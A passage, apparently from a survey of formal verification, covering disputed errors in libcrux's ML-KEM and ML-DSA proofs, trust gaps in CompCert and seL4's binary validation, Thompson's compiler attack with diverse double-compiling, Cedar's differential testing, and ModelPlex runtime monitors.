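Symbolic Software's answer, *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, is dated the same day and reports two errors in the specification of ML-KEM and one in a proof. A week later, Symbolic Software reported a fourth error, in the specification behind some ML-DSA proofs. None of these findings was public when Bhargavan published his statement.

The first concerns rounding. ML-KEM compresses numbers from 0 to 3,328 into d bits and later expands them again. To round a division to the nearest whole number, one adds half the divisor before dividing. Expanding x should therefore give

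(3329·x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ, rounded down.

The specification wrongly added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. The constant 1,664 is right for compressing, which divides by 3,329. For d = 1, the specification expands 0 to 832 instead of 0. For d = 11, its formula and the correct one agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs, including 0, so Symbolic Software is wrong to claim that they disagree on every input for all the values of d in question.

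The second error was in the specification of encryption, which added polynomials in different encodings without converting them first. ML-KEM uses two encodings of polynomials, one of which makes multiplication fast. The third error was a lemma stating that a function that reads 12-bit numbers returns only numbers that fit in one bit. The lemma should have failed as soon as F* checked it.

F* never checked this lemma, because Cryspen's default build "admitted" the slow modules, meaning that F* accepted their proofs without running the solver. The lemma's proof script also approved every goal when checking was off, and Symbolic Software found no automated build in the repository that turned checking on. But a status table in the same repository listed the module as verified for correctness. Bhargavan had written that all the code must be reverified before any change is merged. If Symbolic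 Software read the build files correctly, that can't have been true of this module.

The fourth error concerned AVX2, a set of instructions that let Intel-compatible processors handle many numbers at once. A function in the F* model of these instructions was supposed to multiply x by y, but its definition multiplied x by x. Several unproved axioms described the function correctly, including one stating that multiplying by a power of two is the same as shifting the bits left. If x is 3 and y is 2, the axiom gives 6 and the definition gives 9, so anyone who used both could derive a contradiction.

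In practice, an attribute hid the definition from F*'s solver, which saw only the axioms. Symbolic Software concludes that the solver would accept incorrect code as correct. That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The quoted axioms are true of real multiplication, so the hidden definition would not invalidate a proof that used only those axioms. But a proof library that contains a contradiction isn't a sound foundation, and nobody had proved the axioms correct.

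The Rust code computed the right values in all four cases, so Bhargavan's sentence still holds, but only technically, if "verified code" means the code that runs. Where F* never compared the code with its specification, the code wasn't verified. Had someone run the full ML-KEM proof, it would have failed because the correct code didn't match the wrong formula, and the developers would have found the error.

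Outside testing also suggests that the running ML-KEM code is good. The blog post *cross checking post quantum kem part 2* reports no disagreement between libcrux and other implementations in about 10 million test executions. The ML-DSA code has a worse record. Snyk's *Improper Verification of Cryptographic Signature Affecting libcrux-ml-dsa package* (2026) dates another flaw, in the AVX2 code for verifying signatures, to 5 May. That code mishandled a case in which it should have rejected the signature. It is unclear from GitLab's summary whether a proof covered the function. If one did, this flaw would be a much stronger counterexample to Bhargavan's claim than the earlier four.

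The two sides also disagreed about disclosure. Symbolic Software complains that Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and then merged the same fixes under another name. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that strongly favours Kobeissi, quotes Bhargavan telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". By 25 March Cryspen had submitted its own advisories, with the severity ratings Kobeissi had proposed. The same post reports that Valsorda criticised Kobeissi's conduct but thought the nonce bug seemed valid.

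### Five kinds of failure

Kobeissi sorts the failures into five types, which Red Sky Alliance describes in its summary. The table pairs each type with a bug that fits the description.

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Processor-specific code behaves differently from the model | the fallback that corrupted SHA-3 |
| Code that calls verified functions omits a check or mishandles an error | a wrapper crashed on a malformed message, although the verified function had correctly returned an error |
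| The specification omits something that real uses require | the ECDSA code accepted a second form of each signature, which Bitcoin's rules forbid |
| Code that joins verified parts contains a simple mistake | Ed25519 key generation forced five bits of the seed to constant values before hashing it, leaving 2²⁵¹ possible seeds instead of 2²⁵⁶ |
| The specification or proof is wrong | the ML-KEM rounding constant |

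A program that meets its specification can still have the third type of failure, so this type belongs partly to the gap between what people want and what the specification states. The last type is the most serious for verification, because reviewers tend to spend their time on the unverified code.

Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, but he thinks Amazon manages them better. According to Red Sky Alliance, Amazon states that its proofs cover only portions of its libraries, checks the proofs automatically on every code change, and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on which platforms. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, for example, limits its claim to the memory safety and functional correctness of two algorithms in Amazon's library, AES-256-GCM and SHA-384.

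### Gaps in hax itself

The first paper was about proofs that nobody had run or that used the wrong specification. In *Verification Facade* (April 2026), Kobeissi asks whether hax could mislead someone who does run the proofs, and identifies three classes of semantic gap.

In the first class, translation infidelity, the model behaves differently from the Rust program. For example, hax treats overflow as an error, as Rust does in debug builds, but in Rust release builds the number normally wraps around. F* proves that overflow can't happen when callers satisfy the precondition, so the difference matters only if an unverified caller breaks it. The model then stops with an error, while the real program continues with a wrong number. The OCaml version of eucl_dev has the same weakness, since it depends on its callers never passing zero.

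Loops can also cause trouble. To prove that a while loop ends, the programmer supplies a quantity that shrinks on every pass. If the programmer forgets, hax uses the constant 0, which can't shrink, so the prover can't establish anything useful about the loop. A tutorial on Cryspen's site shows Lean reporting the impossible goal 0 < 0 until the programmer supplies a proper quantity. Someone who sees that error can fix it, but Symbolic Software writes that projects using F* often admit modules with such loops instead.

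Kobeissi calls the second class unverifiable trust boundaries, where the library declares an operation without stating what it returns. It did this for rotating the bits of a number, an operation many ciphers and hash functions depend on, so F* could not check whether code rotated by the right amount.

The third class is specification gaming, in which a programmer uses an annotation to assume a fact without proof. Such annotations are useful for facts that a tool can't prove, but a false assumption can make every later proof succeed. Reviewers can search for these annotations, as they can for Lean's overrides.

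Kobeissi wrote five small programs to demonstrate the gaps. All five passed functional tests, and hax translated them without warnings. They show what hax can miss, but because he constructed them, they don't show how often real code has such flaws.

Symbolic Software considers some of the gaps easy to close. Changing the default for loops takes one line, and the library could define rotation instead of just declaring it. hax's treatment of references is harder to fix, as is its failure to model the code that Rust runs automatically when a program has finished with a value, which might wipe a key from memory. Symbolic Software thinks hax would have to start from MIR, as Aeneas does, to fix these problems.

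Cryspen's developers were already merging Aeneas into hax by the end of April. The Lean backend of hax 0.4 now uses Aeneas, and Cryspen (since renamed pereq) used that backend to verify the SHA-3 code in a version of libcrux for small devices. The change doesn't repair the old F* proofs. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved properties of Signal's protocol library from its machine code instead of translating the source.

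### What "formally verified" should tell a user

Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* calls libcrux's ML-KEM code "formally verified for panic-freedom, functional correctness, and secret independence". This description does not specify the modules or processors for which Cryspen had proved these properties. According to flyingpenguin, 58.4% of the deployed ML-KEM code has checked proofs, and the version that uses Arm's vector instructions has none.

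The build file for libcrux's ML-DSA code named 27 modules for verification, mostly for arithmetic and encoding. It admitted, or accepted without proof, the top-level code for signing, verifying signatures and generating keys, which users would expect "verified" to cover.

The two sides largely agree in principle. Bhargavan wrote that publishers should be precise about guarantees and that Cryspen had begun revising its documentation that week, but he maintained that the repositories already documented which modules and properties were proved. Kobeissi's best evidence against this is the status table, which was wrong about the serialization module and would have misled even a careful user who checked it.

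A publisher who calls software formally verified should therefore state which modules the proofs cover, which properties they establish and against what specification, and which processors they apply to. Users also need to know which axioms the proofs assume and whether the prover checked the proofs for the current release. These statements can be brief. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) states in one sentence that its proofs for one library cover the portable version but not the versions that use vector instructions.

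Kobeissi recommends publishing this information as a machine-readable list and running the full proofs on every change. He also wants proof scripts to fail when checking is off, because Cryspen's scripts approved everything in that case. Generating the list from the build would be safest, since the libcrux build files recorded which modules F* had skipped even while the status table listed one of them as verified.

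## Verified compilers and proofs about the binary

The libcrux proofs are about Rust source code, but a phone runs the machine code that a compiler produced from it. If the compiler has a bug, that machine code may lack the properties proved about the source. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested 11 C compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently compiled others incorrectly.

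According to Leroy, some makers of safety-critical software turn off all optimisation and review the generated assembly by hand. The review is slow, and the unoptimised code runs more slowly. Compiler bugs can also occur with optimisation off, and Yang and colleagues found 23 such bugs in GCC and LLVM.

### Three ways to trust a compilation

Leroy describes three better approaches. Here S is a source program, C is the compiled code, and S ≈ C is the claim that C preserves the meaning of S.

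- The developers of a verified compiler prove once that whenever it turns S into C, S ≈ C.
- In translation validation, a separate program called a validator compares S with C after each compilation and accepts C only if it can establish S ≈ C.
- A certifying compiler produces C together with a proof that C has some property, such as never accessing memory it shouldn't. Whoever receives the code checks the proof.

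A verified compiler may refuse to compile a program, and even one that refused every program would count as verified. A validator can also reject correctly compiled code, because no algorithm can decide in every case whether the compiled code preserves the source program's meaning. An unverified compiler whose output must pass a validator that has been proved correct gives the same guarantee as a verified compiler. This saves work when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Certificates suit code from untrusted sources, since the recipient has to trust only the proof checker, but they usually cover less than the full meaning of the program.

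CompCert uses the first two methods. Its developers proved most passes correct. For some others, unproved code produces the output, and a checker that was itself proved correct inspects it.

### CompCert's theorem

In simplified form, CompCert's main theorem is:

If CompCert compiles S to C, and S has a behaviour B that does not "go wrong", then C also has behaviour B.

A behaviour records whether the program stops, runs forever or goes wrong, and the system calls it makes for input and output. It does not include running time or the contents of memory during execution.

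A program goes wrong when it does something undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. For the theorem to apply, somebody has to show separately that the source never does this. But CompCert defines some operations that the C standard leaves undefined, including signed additions that overflow, so Bloch's first repair of binary search in C, which relied on such an addition, has a definite result under CompCert.

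The version of CompCert Leroy describes has 14 passes and eight intermediate languages. He reports that many translations textbooks treat as obvious were surprisingly hard to prove correct. The proof didn't cover the parser, the assembler or the linker. At first it assumed that CompCert compiled the whole program as a single module, but the developers later extended it to files compiled separately and then linked.

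### Six CPU-years of random programs

Yang and colleagues found their bugs with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program prints a checksum of its variables. The team compiled each program with several compilers and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the majority, that compiler was probably wrong. The comparison works only if the program has a single correct result, so Csmith must avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 cases where the C standard leaves a choice to the compiler.

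The first wrong result from CompCert came from a function that returns whether −1 ≤ (1 && x). The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the function should return 1. The compiled code returned 0 because it used an unsigned comparison instead of a signed one, which treats −1 as 4,294,967,295. This bug and five like it were in the unverified front end, which prepares the source for the verified passes.

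Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. To reserve 44,432 bytes of stack, CompCert generated an instruction that stores −44,432 in a 16-bit signed field, whose minimum is −32,768. The model omitted this limit. The assembler rejected the instruction, so the bad code could not have been run.

CompCert's main developer responded by extending the verified part to cover C's implicit conversions. Yang and colleagues then spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert, and as of early 2011 they could not find any wrong code in its development version. CompCert was the only compiler they tested for which this was true. The others all had bugs in the middle stage, which transforms and optimises the program and is verified in CompCert.

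The absence of Csmith-detected bugs in CompCert's verified middle end is good evidence that the proof worked, because outsiders ran the tests and found middle-end bugs in every other compiler they tested. The evidence is limited because Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, recursion or function pointers, and CompCert optimised only lightly, which left less room for bugs.

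Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, and found no bugs. But the first million exposed only one bug in GCC, and the second exposed none in GCC or Clang. By then, random tests on this scale could barely distinguish CompCert from ordinary compilers. CompCert's proof, however, also covers programs unlike any that Csmith generates.

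### What CompCert's users still trust

In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, David Monniaux and Sylvain Boulmé examine where CompCert could still produce wrong code. They cover the official version and two variants, including CompCert-KVX, which adds optimisations and support for the KVX processor.

CompCert now has a verified parser, but unverified code still simplifies the parsed program and works out its types. In one test program, a four-byte array named t hid a three-byte array with the same name, and the next declaration on the same line used the size of t. CompCert used 3 instead of the 4 that C's rules require.

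Most of the bugs were in the steps after the verified passes. Those passes produce a data structure that describes assembly instructions, and unverified OCaml code expands some of these instructions and prints them all as text. CompCert-KVX printed "nand" instructions as "and". The assembler accepted them because "and" is a valid instruction, and the mistake went unnoticed until somebody compiled random programs. A more serious bug was in the code for copying blocks of memory. On four processor families, a faulty test of whether two registers were the same caused CompCert to produce wrong machine code without a warning.

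Other mistakes were in the model of assembly language, which lists the registers each compound instruction overwrites. On several processors the list was incomplete. This apparently did no harm, because CompCert never kept anything important in the missing registers. For some instructions, though, the missing register was the one that holds the function's return address. Many compilers leave that address in its register throughout any function that calls no others. If CompCert's developers had added this optimisation for those processors, they could have proved it correct and still produced programs that jumped to the wrong place.

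Memory also never runs out in the model, so a request for memory always succeeds. A verified optimisation could therefore, in principle, delete a programmer's check for a failed request, though Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that does.

Linking code from different compilers adds further assumptions. When a 32-bit number sits in a 64-bit register, the compilers have to agree on what the upper half contains. If CompCert expects zeros and code from another compiler leaves arbitrary bits there, a call between them can go wrong. The CompCert manual lists where CompCert differs from other compilers, but people wrote that list by hand rather than deriving it from a proof.

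Users also trust the assembler and linker. For some processors they can buy Valex, which checks the final binary against CompCert's output, and a research version of CompCert, CompCertELF, includes a verified assembler for x86. Rocq has had about one critical bug a year, but Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that CompCert's developers would accidentally trigger one and so accept a faulty optimisation.

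Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs in CompCert's verified passes, and none that came from extraction or from the external OCaml functions that CompCert calls. They conclude that researchers pay too much attention to extraction and external functions, and that testing the printing code and checking the assembly model against real processors would achieve more. CompCert's record supports this conclusion, but it is less clear that the advice applies to Lean, where handwritten replacements for verified definitions have caused several bugs.

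### When an outside function isn't a function

CompCert calls OCaml code for some difficult jobs, such as choosing which variables to keep in processor registers. Its developers declare only the types of these OCaml functions in Rocq. CompCert doesn't assume that their answers are good, and it can check them and reject bad ones. But by declaring them as Rocq functions, the developers assume that each one always returns the same answer for the same input.

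As with the clock in the payment example, this is false of any OCaml function whose result changes between calls, such as one that returns a counter's value.

Monniaux and Boulmé show that comparing memory addresses causes the same problem. OCaml can quickly check whether two values are stored at the same address, which is a useful shortcut because values at the same address must be equal. If x and y are both 1 but stored separately, the check returns "true" for x and x but "false" for x and y. Yet x = y in Rocq, so Rocq users can prove that the check gives the same answer in both cases.

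CompCert's register allocator keeps a few variables between calls, so it might return different results for the same input. This would matter only if the verified code called it twice on the same input and relied on the results being the same. Monniaux and Boulmé think this is unlikely, but add that "it is not obvious that this cannot happen".

CompCert-KVX models some external functions as returning any of several possible results, so two identical calls may return different results. This is sound, but all code that calls such a function must also allow for several results. Converting CompCert to this approach would mean rewriting much of it to fix a problem that has not yet caused a known bug.

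### Matching seL4's binary to its source

The seL4 team tried CompCert on its kernel and decided against relying on it. Sewell, Myreen and Klein, in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, explain that CompCert's proofs and seL4's use different logics and different formal readings of C. The two readings are most likely to disagree where operating-system code deliberately breaks the C standard. GCC also produces faster code, as Spinale (2025), in *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story*, points out. So in 2013 Sewell and colleagues used GCC and validated its output in three steps:

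1. They converted the Isabelle model of each C function into a graph of assignments, branches and calls, and proved in Isabelle that the graph refines the model.
2. A decompiler in HOL4 read the machine code. For each piece, it produced a mathematical function describing what the code does, with a proof based on a detailed model of the ARM processor. Another tool turned these functions into graphs.
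3. For each pair of graphs, a comparison tool asked an SMT solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions) for an input on which the two would give different results. If no such input exists, the binary function matches the C function.

Sewell and colleagues illustrate the decompiler with a C function that returns (i + j) / 2 for two unsigned integers. GCC compiles it to three instructions, which add the numbers, shift the sum right by one bit and return. If i and j are both 2³¹, the sum wraps around to 0, so the C function and the binary both return 0 instead of 2³¹. Validation still succeeds, because GCC compiled the function correctly. Only a proof about the source could catch this error, which is the midpoint bug from binary search.

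The graph of each C function has an error node, which execution reaches if, for example, a signed addition overflows or a pointer is null. The comparison tool can assume that execution never reaches this node, because the earlier proofs about seL4's C code established that condition, which CompCert's theorem leaves to the user.

Loops need extra work because a solver can't check an unlimited number of passes. If a loop has a small fixed limit, the tool checks each pass separately. Otherwise it looks for a relation between the variables in the two versions of the loop and proves by induction that the relation holds on every pass. An untrusted search program generates the relation and a separate checker tests it, so a wrong relation should make the proof fail instead of letting a wrong binary through.

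The method worked for every function that the C proof covered when the kernel was compiled with GCC 4.5.1 at optimisation level 1. The kernel had about 9,500 lines of C and 11,736 instructions. System calls were 15 to 20% slower at level 1 than at level 2, seL4's usual setting. At level 2, Sewell and colleagues could validate most functions without loops. The method did not cover the handwritten assembly or the code that controls hardware directly at either level.

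Little of the comparison was manual. By contrast, Gernot Heiser's 2026 article *seL4* gives the effort for the original C proof as 11 person-years.

Validating seL4's binary removes the compiler and linker from the trusted computing base, along with the tool that translates the C source into Isabelle. If that tool mistranslated a line of C, the proofs would be about the mistranslated version, but the binary would be compared with that same version. If the two matched, the theorems would still hold for the binary. If they didn't, the validation would fail.

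In exchange, users have to trust the ARM model, the SMT solvers and the comparison tool. In 2013, the conversion of decompiled functions into graphs had no proof of correctness, and the checker didn't verify that the tool had correctly merged called functions into their callers. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) describes work on repeating the comparison with more dependable tools.

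### Which seL4 binaries have a proof

seL4 runs on many processors, and most of the versions with proofs have them only for the C code. The table combines seL4's *Verified Configurations* with a later announcement from seL4 that completed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm.

| Processor | Proved about the C code | Binary proof listed |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite board) | functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality | yes |
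| 32-bit Arm (three other configurations) | functional correctness | no |
| 64-bit Arm | functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V | functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality | no |
| 64-bit x86 | functional correctness, without the optimised path for common calls | no |

The RISC-V entry is surprising because Heiser (2021), in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, announced a binary proof for RISC-V, the first such proof for a 64-bit architecture. Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness* also describes tools for ARM and RISC-V. The list of configurations doesn't explain the difference, but Spinale gives a possible reason, which is that the original comparison tool needs updating for changes in seL4 and GCC.

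Spinale is writing a replacement. By September 2025 he had finished the part that checks proofs but not the part that searches for them, and he hoped to add support for 64-bit Arm and optimisation level 2. In seL4's summit abstracts (2026), he describes continuing work with funding from the seL4 Foundation.

On 64-bit Arm and x86, the compiler is still in seL4's TCB, although Heiser's 2026 article states that seL4's proofs take it out. The risk is probably small but real. seL4's page about its proofs reports no functional defects in verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code, including assumptions about the compiler.

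### Proofs that reach the processor

CompCert's own executable comes from OCaml's unverified compiler. In work first reported in 2014, CakeML's developers avoided this step by having their compiler compile itself inside HOL4. This is the method Kumar and colleagues used for their word-counting program, applied to the compiler itself. The result was a sequence of bytes and a theorem that those bytes implement the verified compiler.

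Monniaux and Boulmé doubt that generating machine code directly is clearly safer than extraction to OCaml. A compiler that does so needs its own model of the instructions and of how functions call each other, and both are easy to get wrong. OCaml's code generator has far more users, who have had more chances to find its mistakes. A problem like CompCert's oversized stack instruction later appeared in CakeML's code for MIPS processors. The theorem removes much code from the TCB, but what remains has had less testing.

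In 2019 Andreas Lööw and colleagues extended CakeML's proof to hardware. They designed a simple processor called Silver and proved in HOL4 that its circuit description implements its instruction set. They combined this proof with the compiler proof to get theorems about what the circuit does when it runs a compiled program. They also ran the CakeML compiler itself on Silver, implemented on a reprogrammable chip. The chip and the tools that turn the circuit description into its configuration are unverified.

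At MIT, Andres Erbsen, Samuel Gruetter and colleagues built a comparable chain in Rocq for a small device that switches a light on and off in response to network packets. Their 2021 theorem covers the application, the device drivers, the Bedrock2 compiler and a RISC-V processor. The specification describes only the signals between the processor and its attached devices.

Joining the compiler and processor proofs removes the need to trust a model of the instruction set, which CompCert's users have to do. In the MIT chain, both proofs use the same model of the RISC-V instructions. If that model contained an error like CompCert's missing registers, one of the proofs should fail, because the real circuit would not match the model. The final theorem doesn't mention the instruction set, but its users still have to trust the specification, Rocq's kernel, the network hardware and the tools that produce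 the physical circuit. The theorem also concerns only what the device may do, so a device that froze would satisfy it.

Both systems are far simpler than a phone or a server, with one slow processor core and no ordinary operating system. But other languages can reuse the compiler part. Magnus Myreen, one of CakeML's developers, and colleagues have written a verified compiler from a subset of Dafny to CakeML. A program proved correct in that subset can therefore keep its guarantee down to machine code. Lean's standard compiler is still unverified.

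### Compilers that add secret-dependent branches

A correct compiler can still leak a key. Suppose a cryptographic program has to choose between a and b according to a secret bit s. An ordinary "if" takes a different path for each value of s, and an attacker may be able to tell the paths apart by timing them. Careful programmers use arithmetic instead:

mask = −s

result = (a AND mask) OR (b AND NOT mask)

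The mask's bits are all 1 when s is 1, so the result is a, and all 0 when s is 0, so the result is b. The processor executes the same instructions in both cases, but an optimising compiler may detect that the formula selects a or b and replace it with a branch on s.

In 2024 Antoon Purnal of PQShield found that the Clang compiler could introduce a timing leak into the reference code for Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM. Under some common optimisation settings, Clang turned a deliberately branch-free step into a branch on a secret bit. Purnal demonstrated an attack that timed decryption and recovered a complete private key in less than ten minutes.

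CompCert's theorem would allow the compiler to add a branch that depends on a secret, because the behaviour it preserves includes system calls but not branches. seL4's comparison of the binary with the C code would allow it too, since it checks only outputs and memory. Spectre is a separate problem, because it can leak secrets even from code whose branches don't depend on them.

One remedy is to add leakage to the behaviour that the compiler must preserve. Gilles Barthe, Sandrine Blazy and colleagues did this in 2020 for a modified version of CompCert and proved that constant-time source programs stay constant-time after compilation. Conoly and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for Bedrock2. Most cryptographic code is still compiled with GCC or Clang, so its developers have to inspect or test the binary after each compiler update.

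### A compiler that reproduces an attack

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a different danger in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. An attacker could change a C compiler to recognise two programs. When it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password for the attacker. When it compiles the C compiler itself, it adds both changes to the new compiler.

After compiling the changed source once, the attacker can restore the original, so anyone who reads the source of the compiler or the password program finds nothing wrong. But compiling the clean compiler source with the compromised binary produces another compromised binary.

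A proof about a compiler's source doesn't rule out tampering when that source is compiled. CompCert's theorem, for example, concerns its Rocq definitions, and a malicious OCaml compiler could recognise the extracted program and alter it.

David Wheeler developed a test called diverse double-compiling. It needs a suspect compiler binary A, the source code for A, and a second compiler T that the attacker hasn't compromised in the same way. The test has three steps:

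1. Compile A's source with T. The result, A₁, has different bytes from A because T generates code differently, but it should behave as A's source describes.
2. Compile A's source again, this time with A₁, to get A₂.
3. Compare A₂ with A.

If A faithfully implements its source and somebody originally built it by compiling that source with A itself, A and A₂ should be bit-for-bit identical. If A contains Thompson's attack, the two will differ because A₂ will not contain it. T can be slow and optimise badly, since it only has to compile one program correctly.

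The test requires the compiler to give the same output every time, so developers first have to remove things like embedded dates. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to its source, and the source itself could contain a visible attack. Wheeler ran the test on GCC and on a small Lisp compiler that Wolfgang Goerigk had deliberately compromised, where it exposed the attack.

Nathanaëlle Courant, Julien Lepiller and Gabriel Scherer later applied the method to OCaml 4.07. They wrote a new implementation of enough of the language to compile the OCaml compiler, and used it to reproduce the official binary exactly. This rules out Thompson's attack in that version of OCaml, provided the tools that built their implementation didn't contain the same attack.

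CakeML is less exposed, because its compiler binary is computed inside HOL4 rather than produced by an earlier compiler binary. HOL4 is itself a compiled program, so an attacker could in principle compromise the compiler that built it. But the attack would then have to make HOL4 accept a false theorem about a particular sequence of bytes, which is much harder than adding a password.

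## Testing and monitoring what the proof leaves out

Few languages have verified compilers, so most projects that prove something about a model still ship code that nobody has proved to match it. Their developers can compare the code with the model on many inputs before release, check each step while the system runs, and confirm that the machine has loaded the binary they examined.

### Cedar's two implementations

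Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for rules about who may do what in an application. A to-do app might have one policy that permits people to read any list they own and another that forbids interns from creating lists. Cedar's authorizer allows a request if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does. A separate component, the validator, checks policies in advance for type errors, such as misspelt attribute names. Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error when it runs, so an error in a forbid policy can lead Cedar to allow a request that the policy should have blocked.

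*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of Cedar, a 1,673-line model in Lean and a 15,693-line implementation in Rust. The team proved properties of the Lean model, including that a request is always denied if any forbid policy applies and that policies the validator accepts never cause type errors. Customers run the Rust version, which adds optimisations, better error messages and a parser. An earlier model was written in Dafny (Shah, 2024, *A Lean Formalization of Cedar*).

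The team chose differential testing, which runs the Lean model and the Rust production code on the same random inputs and compares the answers. The Lean authorizer is fast enough for this, with a median time of 6 microseconds, compared with 10 for the Rust one. The team could have deployed the Lean code instead, but few programmers know Lean, and debugging might have meant reading the C that Lean generates. Verifying the Rust code directly wasn't practical either, because in 2024 the tools couldn't handle enough of the language.

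Generating good inputs is harder than comparing the answers. If a program picked policies, data and requests independently, most policies would refer to things that don't exist, and the tests would mostly exercise error handling. Cedar's main generator first generates a schema (a list of the types of user, resource and action), then data that fits the schema, and then policies and requests that refer to the data. A second generator deliberately allows type errors. In the main generator's output, 35.5% of the conditions were just "true" or "false", which test very little. The team added a generator that builds expressions of all types, and only 9.7% of its true-or-false expressions are just "true" or "false".

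In 2024 each kind of test ran for six hours a day. Pant (2026) says in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* that the tests now make about 100 million comparisons a night in total, and that AWS ships no version until the two programs agree.

| What the team did | Bugs found by 2024 |
|---|---|
| tried to prove the validator correct | 4 |
| compared the Rust and Lean authorizers | 6 |
| compared the Rust and Lean validators | 4 |
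| printed random policies and parsed them again | 6 |
| did the same after automatic formatting | 2 |
| ran policies that the validator had accepted | 3 |
| fed random bytes to the parser | 0 |

Testing found 21 bugs, 10 of them by comparing the Rust code with the Lean model. The other 11 came from property-based testing, which checks a stated property of the Rust code on random inputs and needs no model.

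A disagreement between the Rust code and the Lean model doesn't show which is wrong. In one case the Rust code accepted octal numbers in internet addresses, and in another the Lean model rejected a valid address. In a third, the two programs measured the length of a string in different units. The word "café" has four characters but usually takes five bytes. The team dropped the string-length feature because they decided it would confuse users.

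Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that testing missed. The Rust code mishandled "in", the operation that decides whether a user belongs to a group, and the generators never produced an input that exposed the mistake. Some of the other bugs were in functions that no test called. The validator could also run forever on inputs so unlikely that random testing never produced one. The team found that bug when they tried to prove that the validator always finishes.

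### What 100 million agreements imply

Suppose the two programs disagree on a fraction p of the inputs that the generator produces. If the tests are independent, the chance that n of them all agree is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the value of p that makes this chance 5%, solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

This works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. If p were larger than 3/n, a run with no disagreements would happen less than 5% of the time. A tester who sees such a run can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. For 100 million tests the limit is 3 in 100 million, so a service that answers a billion requests a day could still get 30 wrong.

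Even this assumes that real requests have the same distribution as the tests. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a generator that produces 0 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time, and so on. The chance of a number above 30 is one in 2³¹, or about one in 2.1 billion. At 100 million tests a night, a tester would wait about three weeks on average to see one.

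Ng and colleagues wrote Basalt, a Lean library for proving facts about a generator, such as how likely a given output is. Developers can also use it to prove that a generator can produce every valid input, which no amount of sampling can show. Ng and colleagues have used Basalt to build a new generator for Cedar. The handwritten one took about six months to reach a working draft, and the team has had to change it in 39 of the 41 months since its release. Proofs about the generator make each test more informative, but they don't verify the Rust code.

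The 3/n rule also assumes independent tests, and Cedar's aren't quite independent. Its fuzzer favours inputs that reach code it hasn't run before, so each input depends on earlier ones. This probably finds more bugs than independent sampling would, but it makes 3 in 100 million only a rough guide.

None of this limits an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random. If a bug occurs for exactly one value of a 64-bit number and the generator picks all values equally often, 100 million tests a night would take about 500 million years on average to hit it. An attacker who reads the source code and spots the value needs only one request. The bug in Lean's string slices was similar, since it appeared only at positions far beyond the end of any real string.

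Differential testing runs compiled programs, so a bug in the Rust compiler or in one of Lean's overrides can make their outputs differ. The tests can't reveal a mistake that both programs share, and if one team writes both, it may misread a requirement the same way each time.

### Turning a proof into a monitor

Tests like Cedar's, or those in the PK toolkit for distributed systems, sample a program's possible behaviors, while a runtime monitor checks what the program does as it runs. Much of the work on monitors proved correct concerns vehicles and robots, because nobody can prove in advance that a road or a motor will behave like the equations in a model.

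*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive a monitor from a safety proof. The model is a loop that alternates between a controller, which chooses an action, and a plant, the physical surroundings, which is described by differential equations. An engineer uses KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for such systems, to prove that if the system starts in a safe state, it stays safe however long the loop runs.

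Take a car moving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes can reduce its speed by 5 metres per second every second, and its controller runs at least every 0.1 seconds. Braking from speed v at rate b takes v²/(2b), here 400/10 = 40 metres. The car also covers 2 metres before the controller can act again. The controller may therefore keep its speed only if the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

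d ≥ 0.1·v + v²/(2b) = 2 + 40 = 42 metres.

Otherwise it must brake. Suppose the real controller is a neural network that outputs a command to maintain speed when the car is 41 metres from the obstacle. The monitor overrides this command and brakes, and the car stops 1 metre from the obstacle. If the obstacle could move, the car would need more room. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) includes a term for how far an obstacle can travel while the robot brakes. For a pedestrian walking towards the car at 1.5 metres per second, that adds about 6 metres.

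Mitsch and Platzer check whether the model allows each step, so that the system can react while the fallback still works. Monitoring the safety condition itself, that the car hasn't hit anything, would be simpler, but it would detect a violation only after the crash. An alarm that goes off when the distance falls below 40 metres would also be too late, because full braking would no longer stop the car in time.

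To get this check, KeYmaera X starts from a formula stating that some run of the model leads from the old values of the variables to the new ones. The formula contains loops and differential equations, which a moving car has no time to solve. The prover rewrites it into ordinary arithmetic and proves that the arithmetic implies the original formula. The car's computer then only has to put in the numbers. ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor:

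- A controller monitor checks an action before it takes effect. The 42-metre rule is an example.
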